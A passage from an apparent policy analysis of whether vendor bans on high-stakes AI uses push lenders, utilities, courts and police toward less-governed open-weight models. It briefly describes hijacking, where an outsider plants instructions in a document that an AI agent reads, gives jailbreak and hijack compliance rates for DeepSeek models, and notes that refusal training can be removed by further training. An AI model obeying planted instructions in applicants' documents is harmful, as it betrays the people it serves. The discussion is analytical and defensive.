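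To test whether the reformulation was the cause, the researchers sorted states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths were above or below the median before the change. Heroin deaths rose most where both had been above the median. In the other three groups, combined deaths grew more slowly after the reformulation, so it may have saved lives in places where people had used less oxycodone or had less access to heroin.

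Evans and colleagues' figures also allow a rough check of the formula. They estimate that about 0.15% of people who use pain medicines recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, against 0.5% of heroin users, which puts the break-even share at 30%. In a survey they cite of 244 people who had entered treatment for OxyContin abuse, about a third had responded to the new pill by switching drugs, and about 70% of those had switched to heroin, which makes *d* about 23%. That is close enough to 30% that it would have been surprising if the new pill had saved many lives. But people in treatment are not typical, and very few recreational users overall moved to heroin. Those who did were presumably already at greater risk than the average user.

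Later data suggest that deaths did not fall in the long run, a possibility Evans and colleagues had left open because fewer people would become dependent on pills. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed deaths up to 2017 and compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the reformulation. Misuse had ranged from 0.26% of teenagers and adults in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, according to NBER's research summary, *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020). States with more misuse had a sharper rise in heroin deaths straight after 2010, then in deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids from about 2013, and also in cocaine deaths. Their total overdose rate rose too. Earlier misuse of other painkillers did not predict the increase, which makes a general trend in drug use a less likely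 explanation. Powell and Pacula conclude that the influx of new customers helped illegal markets grow and develop new products. This case corresponds to the last row of the table, with a large *m*.

The opioid case is a poor guide to how strongly people want a banned AI tool. A bank's preference for automated credit assessment is nothing like addiction, and no one has measured a difference in harm between AI tools as large as the one between pills and heroin. The finding about supply carries over better. The same reformulation seems to have worked better where heroin was scarce, and substitutes for a closed AI model are available anywhere with an internet connection. The market for those substitutes could plausibly grow too, since each lender that builds on an open-weight model adds to the supply of software and experienced staff, which makes it cheaper for the next lender to switch. Heroin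 dealers, who had no customers demanding safeguards, added fentanyl, but a larger market could make AI tools safer if suppliers began to sell audit logs and testing with them.

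## Are open-weight and in-house systems less governed?

The displacement argument holds only if the substitute is more harmful than the tool it replaces. How far that is true depends on how much of the oversight came from the vendor, though people often take it for granted when the substitute is an open-weight model. A bank that replaces a vendor's model with one on its own servers loses the vendor's oversight but still has examiners, auditors and applicants who can sue it. A police force that makes the same move may be left with few outside checks.

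### What a vendor can and cannot see

The vendor of a closed model trains it to refuse some requests, monitors traffic for misuse and can suspend accounts. It can also fix a fault for all customers at once. In *PRISM*, a proposal for making open models safer, Neumann and Jones (2024) note that closed-model companies can in theory update their filters centrally as new threats appear, while open-model developers give up monitoring and updating once users have the model.

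These controls work best on requests that look harmful, as requests for malware usually do. A request about a loan file looks ordinary, and the vendor can't see how the lender uses the answer.

The vendor also doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so in the earlier loan example it could not have told whether its model wrongly refused 2% of applicants or 5%. Only the lender holds the data on applicants and outcomes needed to check whether refusals fall more heavily on one neighbourhood. Similarly, only the user has data on the chlorine level at a water plant or on what a defendant did after release. Only the user, and whoever has the power to inspect the user, can judge how good the decisions are and how they affect people.

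A vendor does see problems across all its customers, which nobody else can. If a model misreads a certain kind of payslip, complaints from five lenders may reveal a fault that each lender alone would have attributed to chance. A lender that runs the model on its own servers has to find that fault itself.

### What running the model oneself changes

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model decides when the model changes, so the version its staff tested in March can still be the one in use in September. It can log every input and output and keep the logs for as long as a court or regulator might want them. It can also rerun 10,000 old applications to look for bias without paying a fee per request or sending the applicants' data outside the organisation. Some closed vendors also offer fixed versions and strict data terms, so the difference is partly one of degree.

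Financial regulators care about these points. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) calls for moving from validating models at deployment towards monitoring them live, partly because AI models may update continuously. In April 2026 the FCA reported on its work with around 140 firms. One finding, summarised in MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), was that firms struggle to assess whether their suppliers' AI fits their own risk frameworks. A bank with its own fixed copy of a model avoids some of that difficulty.

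An organization that runs an open-weight model itself gives up outside help. No outside provider monitors its traffic for misuse, and its engineers have to find and install any repaired version themselves. It may also know less about the model than it thinks. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Almost all had a model card, and about three-quarters had some safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often consisted of general disclaimers and didn't explain how the model had been tested or where it had failed. Developers also rarely disclosed in a standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's outputs, so users usually can't tell where its behavior came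 from. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

The advantages of an in-house system depend on somebody using them. Complete logs, for example, don't protect an applicant if no one reads them. A large bank employs people to test models, while a town's waterworks may have one person looking after all its computers.

### Hosted models and private servers

Many organisations that use an open-weight model rent access from a cloud company instead of downloading it. The host binds them to its own terms by contract and can cut off their access. In 2025, for example, the *Responsible AI Policy* of Amazon's cloud business required customers who used its AI services for consequential decisions, including access to credit, to assess the risks and arrange appropriate human oversight. A lender that leaves a closed model for a hosted open-weight one may therefore exchange one set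 of conditions for another.

Even so, hosts probably supervise users less effectively than developers do. Klyman found little sign that hosts use filters to enforce each developer's policy, and a customer who rents computing power and installs the model is harder to monitor than one who uses a ready-made service.

Models run on private servers may have no usage terms. Chae and colleagues found that the documentation for only 106 of the 500 models (21.2%) mentioned a use policy, while 61.4% of the models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which leave little or no legal room to restrict use. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy is binding, because American courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that users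 never had to accept.

A lender that runs one of the permissively licensed models therefore breaks nobody's rules and has no vendor-related reason to hide its use. Its compliance staff can examine the system openly, which is an advantage over covert use of a closed model.

Even when open-weight developers write restrictions, they have tended to write fewer than closed developers in the fields at issue here. Neumann and Jones reanalysed Klyman's 2024 data and counted an average of 1.46 restrictions on sensitive economic and justice uses among open developers, against 2.00 among closed ones. For other high-risk uses, including national security threats, open developers had more restrictions, averaging 2.23 against 1.11.

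### How well built-in safeguards hold

An open-weight model comes with some safeguards, because its developer usually trains it to refuse certain requests. Anyone with the weights can weaken or remove that behaviour by training the model further. Closed models are also vulnerable if the vendor lets customers retrain them. Neumann and Jones cite research from 2023 that found little difference between open and closed models in their resistance to malicious retraining. But only a closed model's vendor can withdraw the retrained model.

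The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The American models in the wider evaluation included one with open weights, so the gap may reflect the developer's care as well as openness.

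Some developers have tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model so that users have less to unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material on biological threats from the training data of a small model. The model withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with earlier safeguards, though it could still use such information when a user supplied it. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model is still far more capable of attacks.

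Most of this has little bearing on a loan refusal, since a model that will explain how to break into a network may still assess creditworthiness well. The DeepSeek evaluation's findings on hijacking are more relevant to high-stakes users. In hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. Loan applicants and defendants both submit documents, which could contain planted instructions. The DeepSeek models in that test are now more than a year old, but an organisation that moves to a model with this weakness takes on a risk that its previous vendor may have been reducing.

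### Credit

Lenders face more rules on how they use models than anyone else considered here, and almost none of those rules depend on whose model it is. But the US rules have become looser and patchier in 2026.

Banks check the models they rely on through a routine called "model risk management." Someone other than the model's builder examines the design, compares predictions with what happened, and repeats these checks over time. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the guidance that American regulators issued in 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation and monitoring, including for products bought from vendors. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize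 a bank merely for departing from it.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text, and agentic AI, which takes actions. It therefore covers a bank that scores applicants with a conventional statistical model, but not one that asks a language model to assess them, whether that model is Claude or one the bank has downloaded. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that regulators' general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to these tools. According to the accounting firm KPMG, supervisors will still criticise a bank if they can link poor model management to unsafe practice or a breach of law.

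The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, published with the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is a recent executive order's term for what the law calls artificial intelligence. The framework covers generative and agentic systems, and credit decisions are the first use it lists. The OCC (2026) suggests that examiners classify a system by the consequences of failure, how independently it can act and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. So a simple program that can start payments may deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts memos.

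The sixteen components of the OCC's supervisory framework include testing, record-keeping, internal audit and vendor risk. A bank that moves to an in-house system would face fewer questions about its vendor and more about its own testing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that AI doesn't change a bank's underlying legal duties.

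This soft guidance matters because examiners visit banks. By June 2026 they were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). No AI vendor visits its customers in this way. But examiners may have less leverage than before. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

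British rules for the largest banks are firmer. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, sets out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023), in force since May 2024. They apply to every model that informs a business decision, "whether developed in-house or externally", and regardless of technology. The PRA also has banks assign responsibility for the whole framework to a named senior manager. *SS1/23* covers only banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, which leaves out many smaller lenders. In April 2026 the PRA extended it to the models these banks use in stress tests (Lagan, 2026, *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*).

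The smaller lenders still have broader duties. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using agentic AI that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting regulatory obligations. A manager who can lose a career over a bad system has the same reason to check it whether OpenAI or the bank's own engineers built it.

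The duty to give reasons covers more lenders than bank supervision does, because in the United States it applies to all creditors, including those that are not banks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or explain how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) applies this to lenders that use AI. Ticking the nearest box on a sample form isn't enough if the box doesn't give the real reason. In May 2025, the bureau withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms, *Adverse Action Notification Requirements in Connection with Credit Decisions* (2022), but this did not end the duty, which comes from the statute.

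In practice, a lender may find the duty easier to meet with its own model, because it can keep the exact version that made a decision and test which facts changed the result. But a language model's written explanation for refusing a loan might not be the true reason, wherever the model runs.

Fair-lending law has changed more. Lenders may not treat applicants differently because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. Until this year, federal credit rules also covered disparate impact, meaning a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one of these groups without sufficient justification. AI bias will often take this form, since a model that isn't given applicants' race can still penalise postcodes where most residents belong to one group. The CFPB's new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability,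 according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026). The bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. A legal challenge is pending, but the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and briefing runs into January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

Disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, 2026), so a mortgage lender still has to check for disparate impact. A car lender in a state without such a law has less legal reason to check, whichever model it uses. The rule change probably altered that lender's oversight more than switching from a closed model to an open one would.

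### Power and water

Electricity and water are both critical infrastructure, but their regulators differ greatly in strength. In North America, mandatory reliability standards known as NERC CIP govern the cybersecurity of the main power grid. Operators of its more important control systems must authorise and document software changes, control access and manage supplier risks. A model that a grid operator installs on such a system counts as software like any other, and the operator can face large fines for breaking the standards.

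American water utilities face much stricter rules on what comes out of the tap than on the computers that control it. Federal law caps the average chlorine level at 4 milligrams per litre, and plants that treat surface water also have to keep enough disinfectant in the water as it leaves. A certified operator has to be in charge. If an AI controller adds too much chlorine, the utility is in breach no matter who made the model. But these limits are mostly enforced by measuring the water after it has been dosed, and they don't prescribe what software sets the dose.

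A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated systems, and to certify that they have done so. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to have states inspect water systems' cybersecurity too. It withdrew the plan that October, after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

Official guidance on AI in control systems is advisory. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Australia's cyber agency and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. "Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, plan for a safe state if the AI fails, and avoid relying on language models for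 safety decisions.

A utility that leaves Claude for Llama would no longer be bound by Anthropic's contractual requirement for an independent controller and a person who can stop the equipment. The official principles recommend similar safeguards, but no contract would require the utility to follow them. A large utility with its own control engineers would almost certainly build the independent controller anyway, but a small one might not think to.

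### Courts and police

Courts have a form of oversight that banks and waterworks lack, because the opposing party can challenge what is submitted. American lawyers can be fined for filing briefs that cite cases an AI invented, whichever model they used. Two New York lawyers were fined for this in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert.

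Some courts also regulate their own staff's use of AI. California's Rule 10.430, adopted in 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use. The policy must forbid staff to enter confidential information into public systems and require them to check the output. A court could meet the confidentiality requirement more easily with a model on its own servers than with a public chatbot.

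Risk scores for defendants show how a vendor can reduce oversight. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced in Wisconsin objected that he couldn't challenge his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. The state's supreme court let judges consider such scores if the scores weren't decisive and the reports carried warnings about their limits. A court that ran an open-weight model could in principle let the defence examine the exact system and rerun the defendant's file with one fact changed. But the court would have to choose to allow this, and neural networks are hard to interpret even with full access.

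Judges don't see most police work. Evidence rules apply to what prosecutors bring to court, and the great majority of American convictions come from guilty pleas, where no trial tests the evidence. If a model suggests whom to stop or which address to watch, and officers then find their own evidence, the defence may never learn that a model was involved. People who are stopped and released have even less chance of finding out.

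Few rules target police AI, and those that do are narrow. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report and to keep the first draft. Utah passed a disclosure rule in 2025. These laws apply to both vendor and in-house tools, but they cover how police write reports, not how they choose suspects. Constitutional limits on searches and arrests also apply, but enforcing them usually requires somebody to bring a court case.

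A vendor's terms add the most governance here. A department that downloads an open-weight model avoids both OpenAI's approval requirement and Anthropic's ban, and in many places it could start using the model the next day without telling anyone outside the department.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act will narrow these differences between sectors in Europe, but an amending law has postponed its main duties. The Act's high-risk uses include scoring individuals' creditworthiness, controlling safety in the supply of water and electricity, and many uses in policing and the courts. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products in August 2027. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August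 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. A provider must manage risks, check the training data, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies and deployers of credit-scoring systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

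An organisation that builds its own high-risk system has the duties of both provider and deployer, and one that adapts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use can too. The EU AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. On paper, a European bank that replaces a purchased credit-scoring product with an in-house one therefore takes on more legal duties. But it loses a second company that did part of the checking, because the provider assesses its own compliance for most of these uses.

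Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. OpenAI's ban is worded similarly. A European police force that downloads a model to escape OpenAI's rule is therefore still subject to a legal ban, while an American one generally is not.

### Who loses most

It is mostly true, as expected, that a large bank loses little governance by leaving a closed model, while a small police force loses a lot. No study has measured this, so the ranking below is a judgment based on the rules.

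The bank is well supervised because examiners visit, it has to explain why it refuses loans, and it has both the staff and the data to test models. American model-risk guidance, the reason usually given, is no longer a strong argument, since it excludes language models and nobody can enforce it. The vendor was never much of a check on most of what can go wrong with a loan.

The police force loses more by leaving a vendor's service because less oversight remains afterward. But it can lose only the oversight it actually had. A vendor's approval process is a real check because it happens before the use begins. A ban that the vendor rarely enforces provides less oversight, and a detective who was already pasting case files into a personal account loses very little of it by switching to a downloaded model.

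A user's size seems to matter about as much as its sector. A small lender with no staff to test models may lose more than a big-city police department with its own lawyers and an elected council that reviews its technology. The table assumes that each user is in the United States and moves from a closed model with enforced terms to an open-weight model it runs itself. The losses would be somewhat smaller with a hosted model.

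| User | Outside checks that remain | Likely internal checks | Oversight lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Regular examinations, duty to give reasons, fair-lending law | Model testers, auditors, lawyers | Little |
| Small non-bank lender | Duty to give reasons, fair-lending law, state regulators | Often few | Moderate |
| Grid operator | Mandatory cybersecurity standards, audits, fines | Control engineers, security staff | Little |
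| Small water utility | Water-quality limits, certified operator, light cybersecurity duties | Perhaps one or two people | Moderate to large |
| Court | Appeals, opposing lawyers, evidence rules, some AI policies | Judges and clerks, few technical staff | Moderate |
| Small police force | Courts, in the cases that reach them; a few disclosure laws | Often none for AI | Large |

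## How do organisations respond when the terms forbid a use?

A police force whose vendor forbids a use can drop the plan, redesign it so that a person decides, ask the vendor for an exception, carry on in secret, or move the use to another vendor or an open-weight model. It loses the vendor's oversight only if it moves the use. In the break-even formula, dropped uses count toward the share that stops, moved uses add to *d*, and secret uses add to *k*. Redesigned and specially approved uses fall outside the formula because the terms no longer forbid them.

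### Who reads the terms

The people who first try a model are often not the ones who read its terms. An analyst in a lending department might test a chatbot on old applications for weeks before a lawyer opens the usage policy. By then the department wants the tool, so the lawyer has to work out whether the planned use breaks a rule, how to change it if it does, and what the consequences of a breach would be.

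Law firms tell clients to review vendors' terms early. After OpenAI revised its policy in October 2025, Baker Donelson advised organisations to check their current and planned uses against the new terms. It also advised them to check the terms of Anthropic and other vendors, which might have changed with less publicity, and to update internal rules for employees and suppliers. The firm pointed out that OpenAI's tools would work as before, so a user could still ask for legal or medical advice and get it. The policy's effect therefore depends mainly on someone at the customer organisation reading it and acting on it.

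Many organisations never deal with the developer. A county court might buy case-management software from a supplier that rents a model from a cloud host, which puts three contracts between the court and the developer. Each may have its own rules. Amazon's cloud carried models from seven developers in 2024, and by Klyman's count Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the 127 restrictions. To satisfy every developer with a single policy, a host would have to apply the strictest rule on each point to every model. Microsoft's own code of conduct for AI services requires customers to provide human oversight and control who has access.

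Developers try to extend their rules to downstream users. Under Meta's policy for Llama 2, users agree not to use the model for forbidden purposes "or allow others to" do so, and the licence requires them to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use. A careful supplier will therefore copy the restrictions into its own contracts, and the court may find a ban on criminal justice uses in an appendix to a software agreement. If the supplier was careless, the court may never learn of the ban.

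### Why companies might comply

Klyman expects that companies will mostly follow usage terms and that individuals may not, mainly because companies face more legal risk. A bank has money to lose and employs lawyers to keep it out of disputes, while someone running a model on a laptop has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Klyman adds that most users have no interest in producing forbidden content, so a policy can encourage responsible use without enforcement. This second reason is weaker for high-stakes users, because a ban may cover work they want to do, such as a lender's loan decisions, rather than something most people don't want to do, such as making malware.

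Even if Klyman is right about companies, displacement could still be considerable. A lender that reads a ban on credit decisions can comply by giving up the idea or by choosing a model whose terms don't contain the ban. Klyman conjectures that cautious legal teams might recommend unrestricted models, which is the second option. They would have many to choose from, since most of the popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues examined had permissive licences. An organisation that takes the terms seriously may therefore be more likely to switch than one that ignores them.

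The argument is also limited to private companies, while many high-stakes users are police forces, courts and armies. A software company would find it hard to sue a foreign defence ministry and even harder to collect damages. Most of the remaining flat bans concern state power over individuals, so some of the users they target are probably the least likely to fear a lawsuit.

### Dropping, redesigning or asking permission

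Organisations rarely announce that they have dropped a plan, so public examples tend to come from cases that were already in the news. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that had used its models to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. OpenAI's policy banned political campaigning, and Delphi took the bot down. But according to *The Washington Post*, the political group behind the bot had already asked Delphi to replace OpenAI's model with open-source technology. Campaigning isn't a high-stakes use as defined here, but the ban on it was as absolute as the old bans on policing and infrastructure uses.

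Organisations can now respond to most terms on credit and infrastructure by redesigning the use. A lender that had planned automatic refusals can add a qualified reviewer and, under Anthropic's terms, a notice to the applicant. The law firm Baker Donelson similarly advises keeping a licensed professional involved wherever the output amounts to professional advice, but this doesn't show how many clients do so or how carefully the reviewers read. A court can't make bail recommendations compliant in this way, because Anthropic's terms ban them altogether.

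The remaining option is to ask the vendor for an exception, which it can refuse. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies who wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance. The Pentagon later tried to get Anthropic to loosen its limits, and the dispute ended in a change of vendors. Large public bodies have the most bargaining power, but they also tend to have the most alternatives if a vendor refuses.

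### What vendors have enforced

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million account bans and 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024. About 1,500 of the appeals succeeded. It banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and about 1.45 million in the second half.

These totals don't show how many of the accounts belonged to businesses, or which rules they broke. One spammer can open hundreds of accounts, while a bank may have one account for thousands of employees. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involve groups that the company tracks for abusing AI, for example in cyberattacks. A lender that lets Claude refuse applicants without review could break the terms for years without resembling these groups.

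Business accounts are also harder to inspect. Companies and governments buy cloud services on the understanding that the vendor won't read their data. Microsoft's monitoring of OpenAI's models normally includes human review, but it has let approved customers with sensitive data opt out of that review. The customers with the best case for such privacy often handle loan files, medical records or evidence.

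### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented action against a high-stakes customer shows how much these limits matter. Israel's defence ministry buys software, cloud storage and AI services from Microsoft under standard terms that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after a first review, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken those terms. On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

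Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services. Microsoft and the lawyers worked from the company's own accounts, internal documents and messages, without looking at the ministry's data. They found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had needed journalists to tell it that a customer might be breaking its terms. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), thanked *The Guardian* because its sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

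The ban came too late to stop Unit 8200 from moving its data. The unit appears to have taken the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract of *The Guardian*'s reporting published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Israeli officials later confirmed that the unit had backed up its data before losing access, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication citing *The Times of Israel*. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, also mentions the reported plan to use a competing cloud.

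The military also had the option of moving the surveillance to another Azure subscription. It had hundreds of others, and Microsoft wouldn't explain how it would prevent such a move, according to an Associated Press story in the Manila Bulletin (2025).

This is the clearest example of a customer planning to change vendors because of a vendor's terms, but it is limited as evidence about AI. Most of what is known concerns stored recordings, and it isn't clear how much the unit relied on Microsoft's AI services or what replaced them. Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026) summarises a November 2026 investigation by *The Guardian*, which reported that the Israeli army had used Amazon's facial recognition technology to watch Palestinians and that Amazon had been told. This establishes that a second large vendor was supplying surveillance tools, but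 not that Microsoft's decision led the army to use Amazon, since an army can use several suppliers at once.

Microsoft has since given employees a new channel for reporting suspected misuse, which they can use anonymously, and is strengthening the reviews it does before signing national security contracts. These changes suggest where it thinks the check failed, and neither requires it to read customers' data. Of these measures, only a review before signing could work before a customer has built something it would want to move.

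### Open-weight licences in court and in practice

An open-weight developer has no user account to close, so it would have to enforce its terms in court. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that this would work. A licence gives permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so users need one only if copyright covers the model weights. Henderson and Lemley share the doubts Klyman reports about whether it does, because they see weights as closer to a functional procedure than to a work of authorship. A developer could instead sue for breach of contract, but some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying allowed by copyright law, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

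Henderson and Lemley also note that, apart from suspending accounts, no developer had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or a court order as of December 2024. People had used open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which almost all the licences prohibited, but San Francisco's city attorney, rather than any developer, sued some of the websites responsible. If the legal risk is this small, Klyman's argument has to rest more on companies' caution than on a realistic chance of losing a case. That caution can last a long time without a lawsuit, though it may fade as lawyers notice that developers don't sue.

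Platforms that host models can act without going to court, but they seldom cite a model's licence when they do. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes one such case, in which Hugging Face staff removed a model relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, and cited a section of its licence. It is unclear who requested the removal. Taking down a model's page does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

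The restrictions often disappear when people build on a model, which researchers call licence drift. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) took about 9,000 popular models from Hugging Face and found about 136,000 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, that loaded at least one of them and didn't just mention it in a comment. It then compared each model's licence with the licence of the project that used it.

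The licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project that used it, nearly always because the project had replaced a restrictive licence with a more permissive one. Most of the conflicts involved licences written for machine learning, which often restrict uses. When a model had one of these licences, only 0.4% of projects kept a licence of the same kind.

The 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When the researchers applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same links, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2%. Those rules were designed for ordinary software and don't cover restrictions on use, so the higher figure is probably the better one here. But it only measures conflicts between licences, and the study didn't look for forbidden uses. A program that drops Llama's restrictions might do something harmless, such as suggest recipes.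 Someone who installs the program may also have to download the model separately, and may see the licence then.

Drift seems to come more from carelessness than from evasion. A follow-up study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined permissive licences, which require little more than passing on the licence text and a copyright notice. Even when a model came with both, only 5.75% of the applications built on it preserved the notice. Developers gain little by removing the notice, so most of them had probably never thought about it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found a similar drift towards permissive licences when people adapted one model into another. It interprets this as a sign that pressure towards openness influences developers more than legal enforcement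 does.

This doesn't refute Klyman, because the studies don't separate companies' GitHub projects from those of students and hobbyists. But it does show how a company could break the terms without meaning to. If a bank's engineers build on a GitHub project whose author left out the model's restrictions, the bank's lawyers may check the project's licence, find nothing forbidden and approve it.

### Llama and the Chinese military

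Some users know about the restrictions and go ahead anyway. In a paper from June 2024, six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. They had built it on Llama 2, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters investigation, identified this paper and others. In one, two researchers at a state aircraft maker with military ties used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare. Another described using Llama to help police process large amounts of data.

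Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It could do little about it, because the researchers had their own copy of the model.

ChatBIT may not have been very important. Its makers trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Meta's head of AI research called a drop in the ocean, and they didn't say whether the army had put it into service. It is also an imperfect example of displacement, because the researchers hadn't been using a closed model whose provider then banned them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. But the case does show that a prohibition in an open-weight licence didn't stop a state user that wanted the model and had no reason to fear legal action from Meta.

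Meta soon relaxed the rule for the American military. In November 2024 it opened Llama to American national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* links this change to the ChatBIT story. Presumably Lockheed's lawyers wanted permission before the company built anything on the model. If so, the ban had for a few months restrained the American contractor but not the Chinese army. This fits Klyman's expectation about companies and shows that we can infer little about foreign governments from that expectation.

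### Employees who use unapproved tools

In an organisation, the individuals Klyman expects to ignore the terms are employees. No employee survey seems to cover vendors' terms, but several cover whether employees follow their employers' rules on AI.

The largest survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, including some 32,000 employees. Of those who used AI at work, 44% admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 48% had put company information into public AI tools. Only about a third of employees said their employer had a policy on generative AI, so some of the 44% probably broke older rules, such as those on confidential data.

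Surveys by companies that sell AI or security products tend to report similar or higher figures. In October 2025 Microsoft published a survey of about 2,000 British employees, in which 71% had used consumer AI tools at work without approval and half did so every week. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data leaks, reported in January 2026 that about half of 2,000 employees at large British and American companies used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. Microsoft sells an AI assistant for workplaces and KPMG sells advice on governing AI, so both, like BlackFog, benefit from alarming results. "Unapproved" can also include tools that the employer never considered.

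A slightly older survey, conducted in 2024 by the software company Software AG, came closer to asking about bans. Of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Germany, 46% said they would keep using their own AI tools even if their employer banned them. People may be more willing to defy a ban in a survey than at work, but the figure is high enough to suggest that covert use could matter in the break-even formula.

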